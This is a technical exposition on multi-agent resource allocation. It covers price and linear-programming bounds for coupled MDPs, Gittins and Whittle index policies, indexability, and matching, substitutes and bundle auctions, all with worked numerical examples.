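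Adelman and Mersereau's *Electronic Companion* (2008) contains a one-step example in which the linear-programming bound is tighter than the price bound on average over the random starting states. Two agents share one unit of capacity, and how much each uses depends on its state. One agent uses 0.4 of the unit in one of its states even when idle. The average optimum is 0.9, the linear-programming bound is 1, and the price bound is 1.24. In one of the four joint states, however, the best price gives a tighter bound (0.6) than the linear program (1).

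For many problems, the extra work does not tighten the bound. Adelman and Mersereau proved that the two bounds are equal for restless bandits that serve one agent at a time, provided the best price is positive. Brown and Zhang extended this result to any cap on the number of agents served, with a separate price for each period. When the bounds differ, the gap often stays below a constant regardless of the number of agents.

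Letting prices change over time can matter more than the choice between the two methods. For the two ill patients, the linear program with one fixed value function per agent gives a bound of 7.5, the same as the best constant price, while daily prices give 6.60. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (Fu, Moran and Niño-Mora, 2026) lists newer methods, including one that matches the linear-programming bound with a program that is no larger and often smaller.

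### Where a price fails

In some problems, no price makes the bound tight. Suppose two agents share a single unit tomorrow. Each needs it with probability ½, independently of the other, and it is worth 10 to an agent that needs it. The coordinator sees who needs the unit before allocating it. At least one agent needs it with probability ¾, so the coupled value is 7.5.

At a price λ between 0 and 10, each agent's value after the charge is ½ × (10 − λ), so the bound is λ + 2 × ½ × (10 − λ) = 10. At prices above 10, the bound is λ. The lowest bound that pricing can give is therefore 10, which is no better than the disjoint value.

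| | Probability | Units wanted | Value if the limit holds | Value in the relaxed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither needs it | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One needs it | ½ | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Both need it | ¼ | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | | 1 | 7.5 | 10 |

The agents need one unit on average, which is exactly the amount available. The relaxed problem therefore allows two units to be used when both agents need one, offset by the unit left unused when neither does.

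Adelman and Mersereau proved that the bound at a given price is exact only if some feasible joint policy is optimal for every agent at that price and leaves no unit unused when the price is positive. In the A, B, C example, serving A and then B meets this condition at a price of 5. No price meets it in the current example, because any positive price leaves the unit idle a quarter of the time, and at a price of zero both agents want it a quarter of the time.

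Their linear program does no better. The agents' separate values must add up to at least 10 when only the first agent needs the unit, and also when only the second does. Together, these two sums include each agent's value when it needs the unit and its value when it doesn't, once each. The average bound is half the total of the two sums, so it is at least 10.

A price set after the needs are known, 10 if both agents need the unit and 0 otherwise, would fix this example. But such a price depends on the joint state, a dependence the relaxation was meant to avoid.

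Ye and colleagues tighten the price bound in another way, called information relaxation. They simulate many futures and, for each one, find the best feasible actions for a planner who sees that future in advance. To offset the advantage of foresight, they subtract a penalty, built from the priced values, that averages zero for any policy without foresight. The average result over the simulated futures is still an upper bound, and it is never looser than the original price bound. In the random-need example, foresight gives the exact answer even without the penalty, because knowing both needs in advance doesn't create a second unit. They also analyse an example in which the price bound is arbitrarily loose and their method recovers the exact optimum.

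Each simulated future requires a joint optimization over all agents, so large problems need another approximation. Ye and colleagues apply prices again inside each simulated future, which gives a bound between the other two.

A loose bound makes it hard to judge a policy. *Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* (2026), a benchmark for freight dispatch, requires that at most one truck take each load. To bound the achievable profit, it prices that requirement and keeps each truck's own limits on driving hours, pickup times and appointments. It rounds each truck's clocks in the truck's favour, so the result is still an upper bound. On one simulated instance, this bound was about $1.89 million, 20.7% below a cruder bound of $2,377,500. The policy being evaluated earned $1,273,395, about 68% of the tighter bound. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining third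 a better policy could earn.

Prices on single items can also fail when agents need items in combination, even if nothing is random.

### Dividing the resource in advance

An upper bound on the optimal value limits how much a policy might be missing. Dividing the resource in advance gives a lower bound, a value that some policy is sure to reach. If each agent gets a fixed share and plans alone within it, the agents can't conflict, so the sum of their values is achievable. If rewards are non-negative and agents can go without the resource, the best division is worth at least as much as the most any one agent could earn with the whole resource, because one possible division gives everything to that agent.

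In the random-need example, promising the unit to either agent before knowing who needs it is worth ½ × 10 = 5. The coupled value of 7.5 therefore lies halfway between this lower bound and the price bound of 10.

Meuleau and colleagues turned this lower bound into a policy. In their setting, many tasks compete for a fixed budget that has to last the whole run. Before the run starts, they compute Vᵢ(s,t,m), the value of task i in state s at time t if it has m units to spend. At each step the coordinator then does the following:

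1. It splits the remaining budget among the tasks to make the sum of their values as large as possible.
2. Each task spends what its own plan calls for now, which may be less than its share.
3. The coordinator observes the new states, pools whatever is left and divides it again.

The split in step 1 is quick to compute if each extra unit is worth less to a task than the one before, because the coordinator can hand out units one at a time, each to the task that gains most from it.

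Re-dividing always does at least as well on average as the best fixed division. After one step, the tasks could keep what remains of their old shares. The new division maximizes the same sum, so it is at least as good as the old one, and the same argument applies at every later step. In the random-need example, re-dividing once the needs are known gives the unit to an agent that needs it and earns the full 7.5.

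The policy can still be suboptimal because it ignores the value of the option to re-divide later. Suppose there is one unit, and a third task could use it today for a reward of 6. The division method compares 6 with the 5 that either uncertain task offers and uses the unit today, although keeping it would have been worth 7.5.

Unlike dividing the resource, which undervalues flexibility, the price bound counts more flexibility than the limit allows. For example, if today's reward is 8, a coordinator that values the kept unit at the price bound of 10 will save it, even though keeping it yields only 7.5.

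Without a limit on use per step, the division method handled thousands of tasks and tens of thousands of units in under 15 minutes on 1998 computers. With a limit, a problem with 1,000 tasks and 10,000 units took about 35 minutes. On problems with five to seven tasks, where the optimum could be computed, the method's policy was close to optimal. Those tests were easy, however, and two simpler rules also did well. One took the highest immediate reward, and the other let each task act as if it had no competition. With 100 tasks or more, the division method did substantially better than both, but there was no upper bound to compare against at that size, so these tests don't show how close it came to the optimum.

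The guarantee holds only when the budget is the sole limit, because if use per step is also capped, the separate plans can again overestimate future access.

### A master agent that sets the prices

Bererton, Gordon and colleagues, in *Auction Mechanism Design for Multi-Robot Coordination*, used prices so that robots could plan for themselves. No central planner needs a robot's full model. A master agent sets a price for each shared resource, which could be fuel or the right to cross a bridge at a certain time. The method works in rounds:

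1. The master sends out the current prices, starting from zero.
2. Each robot solves its own MDP with those prices subtracted from its rewards. It sends back only the resources its plan is expected to use and the reward it is expected to earn before charges.
3. The master finds the best mixture of all the plans received so far that balances supply and demand. This small linear program produces new prices.
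4. The rounds end when no robot offers a new plan.

This is Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, a standard way to split a large linear program into smaller ones. It always stops after finitely many rounds and gives the same answer as solving the whole program centrally.

That answer still satisfies the resource limits only on average. Bererton and colleagues describe robots that can break down and tow each other to a repair area. Two robots' plans can each rely on a tow from the other, even though both will be out of action at that moment. The prices don't prevent this because the expected number of tows requested equals the expected number given.

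To deal with this, the robots hold an auction before they act, using the summed-value rule with bids based on priced values instead of the separate optima. The auction guarantees that their current actions are compatible, but the priced values may still depend on help that won't be available.

In one simulation, 15 robots chose among 10 goals and incurred a penalty that grew with the square of their total path length. When the robots assumed cheap fuel, they all headed for the most attractive goal. When they assumed very expensive fuel, each crashed through obstacles to reach the nearest goal. Over 20 random mazes, the results approached the optimum as the master's prices improved.

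The towing simulation had up to nine robots on a 300 × 300 grid, with 360,000 states per robot. The method could handle this size, but the robots queued at the repair area because space, unlike towing, had no price. In simulated paintball against a simple opponent, a team that planned without coordination won 42 of 50 games, and a coordinated team won 48. Bererton and colleagues call the improvement significant, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

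Bererton (2004), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Competition Using Mixed Integer and Linear Programs*, later added whole-number constraints to the linear program. For many problems, the resulting program represents the original limits exactly and still has exponentially fewer variables than the joint MDP. It is harder to solve, however, because the solver must search the whole-number choices by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain the best answer.

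## When serving the highest-ranked agent is optimal

With prices, each agent can plan alone, but the coordinator usually still has to repair the resulting plans. No repair is needed when one server serves one agent per step, waiting agents neither change state nor earn rewards, and later rewards are discounted. The coordinator can then compute a score for each agent from that agent's MDP alone, and serving the agent with the highest score at every step achieves the optimal value of the coupled problem. John Gittins proved this in the 1970s for the multi-armed bandit problem, which many had thought intractable.

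### The Gittins index

Suppose three jobs share one server and the discount factor is 0.9. Jobs A and B each pay 1 after one service. Job C needs two services and pays 1.5 at the second. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, defines the Gittins index of an agent in state s as the best ratio of reward to time:

G(s) = max over stopping rules of [ expected discounted reward until stopping ÷ expected discounted number of services until stopping ]

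A stopping rule uses what has happened so far to decide whether to keep serving the agent, and it must allow at least one service. A and B each have an index of 1/1 = 1. Serving C once earns nothing, and serving it twice earns 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 over a discounted time of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so C's index is 1.35/1.9 ≈ 0.71. After C's first service, its index rises to 1.5, so the server will then finish the job.

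The theorem states that a policy is optimal if and only if it always serves an agent with the highest index. Here that means serving A and B, then C twice.

| Order of service | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, C | 1 + 0.9 + 1.0935 ≈ 2.99 |
| A, C, C, B | 1 + 1.215 + 0.729 ≈ 2.94 |
| C, C, A, B | 1.35 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 2.89 |

The summed-value rule picks the last and worst of these orders, because starting now instead of one step later gains 0.135 for C but only 0.1 for A or B. That comparison leaves out the two steps for which C occupies the server, which the index accounts for by dividing by service time.

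The index also accounts for what the coordinator may learn. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which someone can take a sure 10 or first open one or both of two boxes for 1 each, but may keep only one prize. The first box holds 14 or nothing with equal probability. The second holds 18 with probability ⅕ and otherwise nothing. Looking one step ahead favours the first box, because opening it improves on the sure 10 by 1 on average after its cost, compared with 0.6 for the second.

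The index of a box is the sure amount at which opening it just breaks even. That amount is 12 for the first box, since ½ × (14 − 12) = 1, and 13 for the second, since ⅕ × (18 − 13) = 1. The second box has the higher index, and opening it first is better, with an average of 11.4 against 11.3. If it is empty, the first box can still be opened. This example has no discounting, but the theorem still applies because the process ends once someone takes a prize.

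### Why separate scores are enough

Weber's proof turns the index into a charge that the coordinator pays for each service:

1. Set each agent's charge equal to its index. This is the highest charge per service at which serving the agent, with the freedom to stop at any time after the first service, breaks even on average.
2. If the agent's index later falls below its charge, lower the charge to match. Never raise it.
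3. Under these charges no policy makes a profit on average, so a policy's expected reward is at most the expected charges it pays.
4. Since waiting agents stay frozen, the charges for an agent's first, second and third services don't depend on when those services happen. Each agent's charges also never rise. Early payments count most, so the way to pay the largest discounted total is to take the highest charge available at every step, as the index rule does.
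5. The index rule leaves an agent only when that agent's index has fallen below its old charge, which is a break-even point. Its reward therefore equals the charges it pays, and no policy can pay more.

In the example, the charges are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.71 for each of C's two services. Under the index order, the total discounted charge is 1 + 0.9 + 0.71 × (0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 2.99, which equals the total discounted reward.

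Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, used the same argument to show that an agent adds less to the optimal value when more agents are already present. Job C is worth 1.35 alone, adds 1.215 if A is present, and adds 1.09 if both A and B are present.

The result makes large problems of this kind easy to coordinate, because planning time grows only linearly with the number of agents. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) applies it to a coordinator that runs clients' jobs on a server, and adds payments that give clients a reason to report each job's state honestly. According to Scully and Terenin, the fastest known algorithm finds the indices of an agent with finitely many states in less than cubic time in the number of states.

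The index rule can remain optimal when new agents arrive during the run. In a single-server queue with random arrivals at a constant rate, it minimizes the average delay, but it can fail to do so if arrivals follow an arbitrary pattern.

### A second server

The index rule is no longer optimal when the same three jobs, with the same indices, share two servers and each job can use only one server at a time. A and B have the highest indices, so the rule serves them together and then serves C twice, which earns 1 + 1 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 3.215. Starting C alongside A and finishing it alongside B earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 3.25.

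The proof fails at its fourth step. Taking the highest charges first would collect 1 and 1 at the first time step and both of C's charges at the second, for a total of about 3.28. But C can't receive two services at once, so if A and B go first, one server is idle at the second and third time steps.

A better score would not solve the problem. Suppose there is a fourth job, D, identical to C. The best schedule serves A and B first and then C and D together, which earns 2 + 2 × 1.215 = 4.43. Any schedule that starts C or D at the first step earns at most 4.375. So C should go ahead of B when D is absent and behind B when D is present, but a ranking based on each job separately puts B and C in the same order in both cases.

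Pandelis and Teneketzis (1999), in *On the optimality of the Gittins index rule for multi-armed bandits*, found a condition on the agents' rewards under which the index rule remains optimal with several servers. They also gave examples where the rule fails when the condition is relaxed, and others where the rule is optimal even though the condition does not hold.

Glazebrook and Wilkinson's *Index-based policies for discounted multi-armed bandits on parallel machines* mostly studies policies that divide the agents among the servers at the start and then let each server handle its own agents optimally. Giving A and B to one server and C to the other produces the optimal 3.25, but giving A to one and B and C to the other produces only 3.215, so the division has to take the indices into account. Compared with the optimum, these policies lose at most an amount proportional to the discount rate,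 which is small when the future counts almost as much as the present. The plain index rule's loss is also small then in this example. It is (1.5γ − 1)(1 − γ) for γ above ⅔, or 0.035 at γ = 0.9.

Scully and Terenin show that, without discounting, the index rule is still optimal if a single server must work until k agents have finished. This problem differs from serving several agents at once.

### More than one way to serve an agent

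The theorem also assumes that the coordinator's only choice is whom to serve. Suppose the coordinator may also take a box without opening it. The first box is worth 7 on average unopened. Opening it and keeping the better of its prize and an alternative worth α is worth 6 + α/2 for α between 0 and 14. Taking the box unopened is therefore best when α is below 2, opening it is best when α is between 2 and 12, and taking the alternative without opening the box is best when α is above 12.

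The best way to handle this box depends on the other boxes, because they determine the alternative, and one number per box can't capture this dependence. Scully and Terenin report that the problem with optional opening is NP-hard. The index rule is still optimal if, in every state, the same form of service is best whatever the alternative is worth, but few problems meet this condition. For other problems, there are algorithms that use the Gittins index as one component and have guaranteed limits on their losses.

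### Agents that change while they wait

In a restless bandit, waiting agents also change state. For example, patients get worse, machines wear out and offers expire. The charges in Weber's proof then depend on when each service happens, so the proof no longer works.

Peter Whittle, who introduced the model in the 1980s, started from the price relaxation. Each agent faces a constant charge λ per service, and the Whittle index of a state is the charge at which serving the agent and not serving it are equally good. The coordinator then serves the agents with the highest indices, as many as the limit allows. *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (2026) describes a version in which the coordinator skips agents with a negative index. If agents' states don't change while they wait, the Whittle index gives the same ranking as the Gittins index.

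In the earlier problem, two lasting jobs were worth 10 each and a third was worth 1 at the first step only. With any discounting, the lasting jobs have an index of 10 and the expiring job an index of 1, so under the index rule the server takes the lasting jobs first. This order is optimal and avoids the summed-value rule's mistake.

However, the index rule makes the opposite mistake in the earlier example with two lasting jobs worth 7 each and one worth 6 that expires after the first step. The indices are 7, 7 and 6, so the rule never serves the expiring job. At γ = 0.9 it earns 7 + 6.3 = 13.3, while serving the expiring job first, as the summed-value rule does, earns 6 + 6.3 + 5.67 = 17.97. Delaying a lasting job by one step reduces its value by at most 0.7, but its index is 7 because the calculation subtracts the same charge for every future service. The server has nothing else to do at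 the third step, so serving a lasting job then doesn't delay any other job.

Whittle expected the rule to be suboptimal in general, but conjectured that the loss per agent vanishes as the numbers of agents and services grow in proportion. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) describes this conjecture, and Fu and colleagues note that it has since been proved under an extra condition on how the population evolves. The rule has no general guarantee when there are only a few agents.

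### When the index does not exist

The Whittle index is well defined only if, as the price of service rises, the optimal action in each state switches from serving to waiting and never switches back. This property is called indexability. *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) expresses it as a single critical price for each state, with service optimal below that price and waiting optimal above it.

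This can fail even though a higher charge makes service less attractive, because waiting now can mean more services later. Suppose a farmer can harvest a field today in one visit for 6, or let the crop ripen and harvest it in two visits for 10, with no discounting. With a charge of λ per visit, harvesting today is worth 6 − λ, and waiting is worth the larger of 10 − 2λ and 0.

| Charge per visit | Harvest today | Wait | Better choice |
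|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Harvest today |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | Wait |

The farmer is indifferent at charges of both 4 and 6, so the field has no single index today. A coordinator could pick one, but neither would have the meaning that justifies ranking by index.

Proving indexability usually takes separate work for each model. Whittle wrote that no simple sufficient conditions were known at the time. Niño-Mora describes the usual approach, which is to show first that the best policy for one agent has a simple form, such as serving it whenever its state is past some threshold, and then that the threshold moves in one direction as the charge rises. Many papers assume the first part instead of proving it. Niño-Mora's own method starts with a guess at the form of the policy and checks two conditions, by algebra or by computer. If both hold, the guess is correct and the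 index exists.

*Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for indexability, which is that the advantage of waiting over service never falls as the charge rises. The field example fails this condition because the advantage falls from 4 to −1 as the charge rises from 0 to 5. Even when an agent is indexable, a formula for its index is generally hard to obtain.

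Bertsimas and Niño-Mora used the linear program for the relaxed problem to compute a different index, which exists whether or not the agents are indexable.

### How hard the restless problem is

*The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) shows that minimizing long-run average cost in restless bandits is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no efficient exact method like the index for frozen agents. The problem is this hard even when the server takes one agent per step, nothing is random, and every agent follows the same two transition rules, one for service and one for waiting.

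The result implies that no polynomial-time method finds the optimum for every restless bandit, unless every problem solvable with polynomial memory can also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has ruled out that possibility. The same paper proves, without any such condition, that controlling a general network of queues takes exponential time.

The theorem concerns solving the worst cases exactly. It does not establish how much the Whittle rule loses, and it does not rule out special classes that are easy to solve or approximations with guarantees. Niño-Mora cites an algorithm by Guha and colleagues that guarantees almost half the optimal reward for one class of restless bandits, which includes choosing radio channels whose availability changes over time.

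### Conditions for ranking

- Ranking by the Gittins index is exact if one server takes one agent at a time, agents are independent, each has only one form of service, and waiting agents stay frozen. Rewards must also be discounted, or the process must be certain to end.
- Ranking is generally a heuristic if several servers work at once, if agents can be served in different ways, or if waiting agents change state and every agent is indexable.
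- Ranking by the Whittle index is undefined if some agent is not indexable.

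## When items must be assigned together or in bundles

Ranking agents by a score determines which agent to serve. But a coordinator with several different items, such as a scanner and a technician, must also decide which agent gets which item, and one agent may need both. How hard this is depends on how an agent's value for a set of items relates to its values for the individual items.

### What a bundle is worth

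Dolgov and Durfee compute the value of a bundle of items to an agent from the agent's own MDP. Each action requires certain items, so an agent that holds a bundle w can take only the actions whose required items are all in w. The bundle's value, U(w), is the value of the agent's best policy using only those actions. The items are reusable, like vehicles and tools, and the agent keeps them for the whole run.

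Their example is a delivery firm with a discount factor of 0.9. Every delivery needs a truck. Delivering furniture earns 5 a year and doesn't wear the truck down. Delivering appliances earns 10 but also needs a forklift and wears the truck down, so the firm does best to service the truck the following year, which earns 9. If the truck breaks, the firm earns nothing until a mechanic repairs it, and earns 1 in the year of the repair.

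| Bundle | Value if the truck starts sound | Value if the truck starts broken |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 50 | 0 |
| Truck and forklift | 95.3 | 0 |
| Truck and mechanic | 50 | 46 |
| All three | 95.3 | 86.7 |

If the truck starts in working order, the mechanic adds nothing, because regular servicing prevents every breakdown. If it starts broken, the truck and the mechanic are each worth nothing alone but 46 together, so they are complements. A firm that can afford the truck and one other item should choose the forklift in the first case and the mechanic in the second. A bundle's value therefore depends on the agent's state when it receives the items, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state.

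Complements arise in any task whose stages need different items. Suppose a part earns 10 once it has gone through a drill and then a press, one step each. With γ = 0.9, the drill and the press together are worth 9, but either machine alone is worth nothing.

Substitutes arise when resources offer different ways to reach the same goal. Suppose a courier earns 10 for delivering a parcel today, by bridge or by ferry. Each route needs its own pass and is open with probability ½, independently of the other. One pass alone is worth 5. With both, the courier can try the second route if the first is closed, so the pair is worth 7.5 and the second pass adds only 2.5.

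The second pass has value only because the courier can react to a closed route, so a fixed plan would miss that value. Dolgov and Durfee (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, cite an estimate that the 1997 Mars Pathfinder, whose plans ignored uncertainty, was idle 40% to 75% of the time because plans had failed.

Dolgov and Durfee prove that some MDP produces any given list of bundle values, as long as adding items never lowers the value. One such MDP has a single step and a separate action for each bundle, which requires exactly those items and gives a reward equal to the bundle's value. This MDP is exponentially large and impractical, but the theorem means that a coordinator has to examine the tasks themselves to find out whether items are complements or substitutes, because knowing that the values come from MDPs is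 not enough.

### At most one item per agent

Suppose patient P would gain 10 from the scanner or 9 from the technician, and patient Q would gain 9 from the scanner and nothing from the technician. Each patient can use only one of the two. If the coordinator gives the scanner to the highest bidder, P takes it, Q gets the technician, and the total gain is 10. Matching gives P the technician and Q the scanner, for a total gain of 18.

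Awarding the best remaining pair at each turn earns at least half the optimum if no value is negative. Any pair in the best matching that the coordinator did not award became unavailable when the coordinator awarded another pair with the same agent or item. That other pair was worth at least as much, because the coordinator always awards the most valuable pair available. Each award can block at most two pairs of the best matching, one through its agent and one through its item, so the best matching is worth at most twice the total value of the awards. The example comes close to this limit, and replacing both 9s with 9.99 brings it closer.

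The guarantee requires the coordinator to compare all remaining pairs. If the coordinator instead sells the items in a fixed order and each agent can win only once, an agent may win an item worth 1 to it and then be unable to win one worth 100.

The best matching can be found in polynomial time, so there is little reason to settle for half the optimal value here. The standard Hungarian method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of agents or items, whichever is larger. The problem is easy because the linear program that allows fractional assignments always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. If the bids are the gains that the summed-value rule uses, the best matching gives the rule's best feasible joint action exactly.

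### Prices for substitutes

Matching is not enough when an agent can use several items, but item prices can still work if the items are substitutes in a strict sense, called the gross-substitutes condition. At given prices, an agent's favourite bundle is one with the highest value minus cost. The condition holds if, whenever some prices rise and the others stay the same, the agent still has a favourite bundle that includes every item it wanted before whose price did not rise.

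An agent that uses at most one item satisfies the condition, but the owner of the drilling task does not. At a price of 4 for each machine, the owner wants both, for a profit of 1. If the price of the press rises to 6, the owner drops the drill too, although the drill's price has not changed.

Prices clear the market if the coordinator can give every agent one of its favourite bundles and every leftover item has a price of zero. Any allocation that clears the market has the highest possible total value:

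1. Each agent's value minus cost is at least as high for its own bundle as for any other.
2. Adding over the agents, total value minus total cost is at least as high as in any other allocation.
3. The clearing allocation collects the price of every item, since leftovers cost nothing, so no other allocation has a higher total cost.
4. Its total value is therefore at least as high as that of any other allocation.

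Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford proved in 1982 that clearing prices always exist if every agent's values satisfy the gross-substitutes condition. In their procedure for finding these prices, prices start low, each agent names a favourite bundle, and the price of any item that too many agents want goes up by a small step. This works because, under gross substitutes, an agent never wants to give up an item just because the prices of other items have risen. The final allocation falls short of the best possible total value by at most one price step per item.

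Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, proved that gross substitutes is the largest class of valuations that guarantees clearing prices while including all valuations of agents who use at most one item.

The condition can fail even when each extra item adds less and less value. Suppose a firm has two tonnes to move and earns 10 per tonne. A lorry carries two tonnes and costs 10, while each of two vans carries one tonne and costs 4. The firm prefers the two vans, which give a profit of 12. If the price of one van rises to 8, the profit from the two vans falls to 8, while the lorry still gives 10. The firm therefore switches to the lorry and drops the other van, even though that van's price has not changed.

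### One item at a time with diminishing returns

The firm's values still have a weaker property, diminishing returns, also called submodularity. An item adds at least as much value to a small bundle as to any larger bundle that contains the small one. If all agents have such values, and extra items never hurt, the coordinator can get at least half the maximum total value by taking the items in any order and giving each one to the agent whose value rises most, given what that agent already holds.

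Suppose the first item goes to agent i, whose value rises by g. Compare the best allocation of all the items with what the agents could still gain from the remaining ones:

- The agent that would have had the item in the best allocation loses at most g. The item was worth no more than g to that agent on its own, and diminishing returns mean it adds no more than that to a bundle.
- Agent i already holds something worth g, so its further gain from its best bundle is at most g smaller than the bundle's full value.

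Each award worth g therefore lowers the best total still available by at most 2g, so when the items run out, the awards add up to at least half the original optimum.

This is a sequential auction with new bids after each sale, like the one Koenig and colleagues used to assign targets to robots. The guarantee does not apply to their auction, because winning one target reduced the extra travel a robot needed to visit a neighbouring target.

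A more elaborate algorithm, continuous greedy, does better, achieving 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum, according to *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem* (Pokhriyal, Jain and Aggarwal, 2026). It raises the probability of each assignment in small steps and rounds to a definite allocation only at the end. Improving on 63% is NP-hard if the coordinator can only ask what particular bundles are worth.

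Pokhriyal and colleagues study a coordinator that does not know the bundle values and sees only the total reward after each allocation. It first tries many allocations, several times each, and then keeps using the one that looks best. Over T rounds, its total shortfall against the 63% benchmark grows roughly like T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The coordinator can therefore learn from totals alone, but the guarantee applies only after a very long time, because the number of allocations to try is (agents × items)^8 in the worst case, or about 2.6 billion for three agents and five items.

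### Teams with overlapping rewards

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, extended the one-half guarantee from a single allocation to a whole run of decisions. Their agents move independently, as in a composite MDP, but they share a reward with diminishing returns. For example, a team of drones earns the number of distinct objects it has in view, so a second drone over the same object adds nothing. The method plans for one agent at a time:

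1. Solve the first agent's MDP as if it were alone.
2. Simulate many runs of the resulting policy.
3. Solve the second agent's MDP. Its reward for an action is the average amount that action adds to what the first agent earns in the simulated runs.
4. Continue in the same way, with each agent planning around all the earlier ones.

With K agents, H steps and a team reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the plan earns at least half the optimum minus εKH, with probability at least 1 − δ. The method needs (1/2ε²) × ln(2K|S||A|H/δ) simulated runs per agent, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 10 agents with 100 states and 5 actions each, 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 76,000 runs per agent. The error term εKH is then 2, and the team can earn at most 20.

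The method's policies use only each agent's own state and achieve half the value of the best joint policy of any kind, including those in which every agent observes all the others. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even for a single step.

Each agent plans around what the earlier ones will do at every future step, so this method does not assume free access to anything. However, the model has no limit on joint actions, so it does not apply directly to a shared machine. Expressing the limit through the reward, by counting only the best claim on the machine at each step, would give diminishing returns but invalidate the proof, which requires the patients' transitions to be independent. They would not be, because a patient's health depends on whether the treatment took place, and so on who else claimed the machine.

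Returns can also diminish over time. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026), drones monitor roads, and visiting a road is worth less if a drone saw it recently. The road's value recovers to a fraction 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its maximum ℓ steps after a visit. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum with such rewards, even for a single agent, unless something limits how much past visits matter.

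Zolfimoselo and colleagues measure this by c, the largest fraction by which visits more than m steps ago can reduce the gain from a visit now. Their method lets each agent remember its last m states and guarantees a share (1 − c)/(2 − c) of the optimum, apart from estimation error. In the road example, c = e^(−β(m+1)). With β = 0.5, the guarantee is 28% for agents without memory and 46% for agents that remember three steps. If visits more than m steps ago have no effect, c is zero and the guarantee returns to one half. A longer memory takes more computation, because each agent's planning problem has to include the remembered states.

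### Items that are worthless apart

No such guarantee holds when items are complements. Suppose patient P needs both the scanner and the technician, as in the earlier example, and gains 10 from the pair. Patient Q gains 0.01 from the scanner, and patient R gains 0.01 from the technician. P's honest bids on single items are zero, so Q and R win, and the total gain is 0.02 instead of 10. As Q's and R's gains shrink toward zero, so does the fraction of the optimal total that the coordinator achieves.

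P could bid 5 on each item, hoping to win both. But if another patient bids 6 for the scanner, P ends up with a technician it can't use.

Item prices fail as well. Replace Q and R with one patient, T, who gains 6 from either item and nothing more from having both. The best total is 10, with both items going to P. To keep T from wanting an item, both prices would have to be at least 6, but P won't pay more than 10 for the pair. Giving T one item doesn't clear the market either. The other item would be left over at a price of zero, so T would accept its own item only at zero too, and P would then want both.

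The lowest bound that pricing can give here is 11, at a price of 5 for each item. The two prices add up to 10, P makes no profit and T makes 1. This bound corresponds to a plan in which P holds both items half the time, while T always holds one, the scanner in one half and the technician in the other. Each item is in use exactly once on average, but the plan is impossible because T holds one of the items whenever P holds both. Pricing also failed in the earlier example, where two agents' needs were random, but this example has no randomness.

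### What bundle bids cost

Bundle bids solve the example. P bids 10 for the pair, T bids 6 for either item, and the coordinator picks P. In general, though, each agent has to solve an MDP for every bundle, and the coordinator then has to choose the winning bids. In Dolgov and Durfee's version, a variable z(i,w) is 1 if agent i gets bundle w and 0 otherwise. The coordinator maximizes the sum of z(i,w) × U(i,w), giving each agent at most one bundle and allocating no more of any item than is available.

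Choosing the winners is NP-hard, even if every bid is worth the same. This follows from the clique problem, an NP-hard problem that asks for the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Any network can be turned into an auction with one bidder for each point and one item for each pair of points that are not linked. Each bidder wants all the items that involve its point. Two bids then conflict exactly when their points are not linked, so the largest set of compatible bids is the largest clique, and a fast method for choosing winners would also solve the clique problem fast.

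NP-hardness means that a polynomial-time method for the task would also solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time. Nobody has ruled out such a method, so NP-hardness does not prove that the task takes exponential time. Researchers used to get stronger statements from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. If it were true, finding the largest clique among n points would take time exponential in n, as would choosing winners among n bids.

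In October 2026 OpenAI proved the exponential time hypothesis false. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), slower than any fixed multiple of n. This removes the premise of the argument that choosing winners must take exponential time. P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), so the NP-hardness stands.

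The algorithm has not changed practical auctions. Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, 2026). Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the standard method in practical SAT solvers.

### A program that never lists the bundles

Dolgov and Durfee avoid listing bundles by choosing the allocation and the policies in one mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It uses the same frequencies xᵢ(s,a) as the linear program for the price relaxation. It adds a variable δᵢ(o) that is 1 if agent i holds item o and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes total reward under these conditions:

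- **Possible frequencies.** Each agent's frequencies must fit its starting state and transition probabilities, as before.
- **Supply.** For each item, the sum of δᵢ(o) over the agents is at most the number available.
- **Carrying capacity.** Each agent's items must fit its own limits, such as budget or space.
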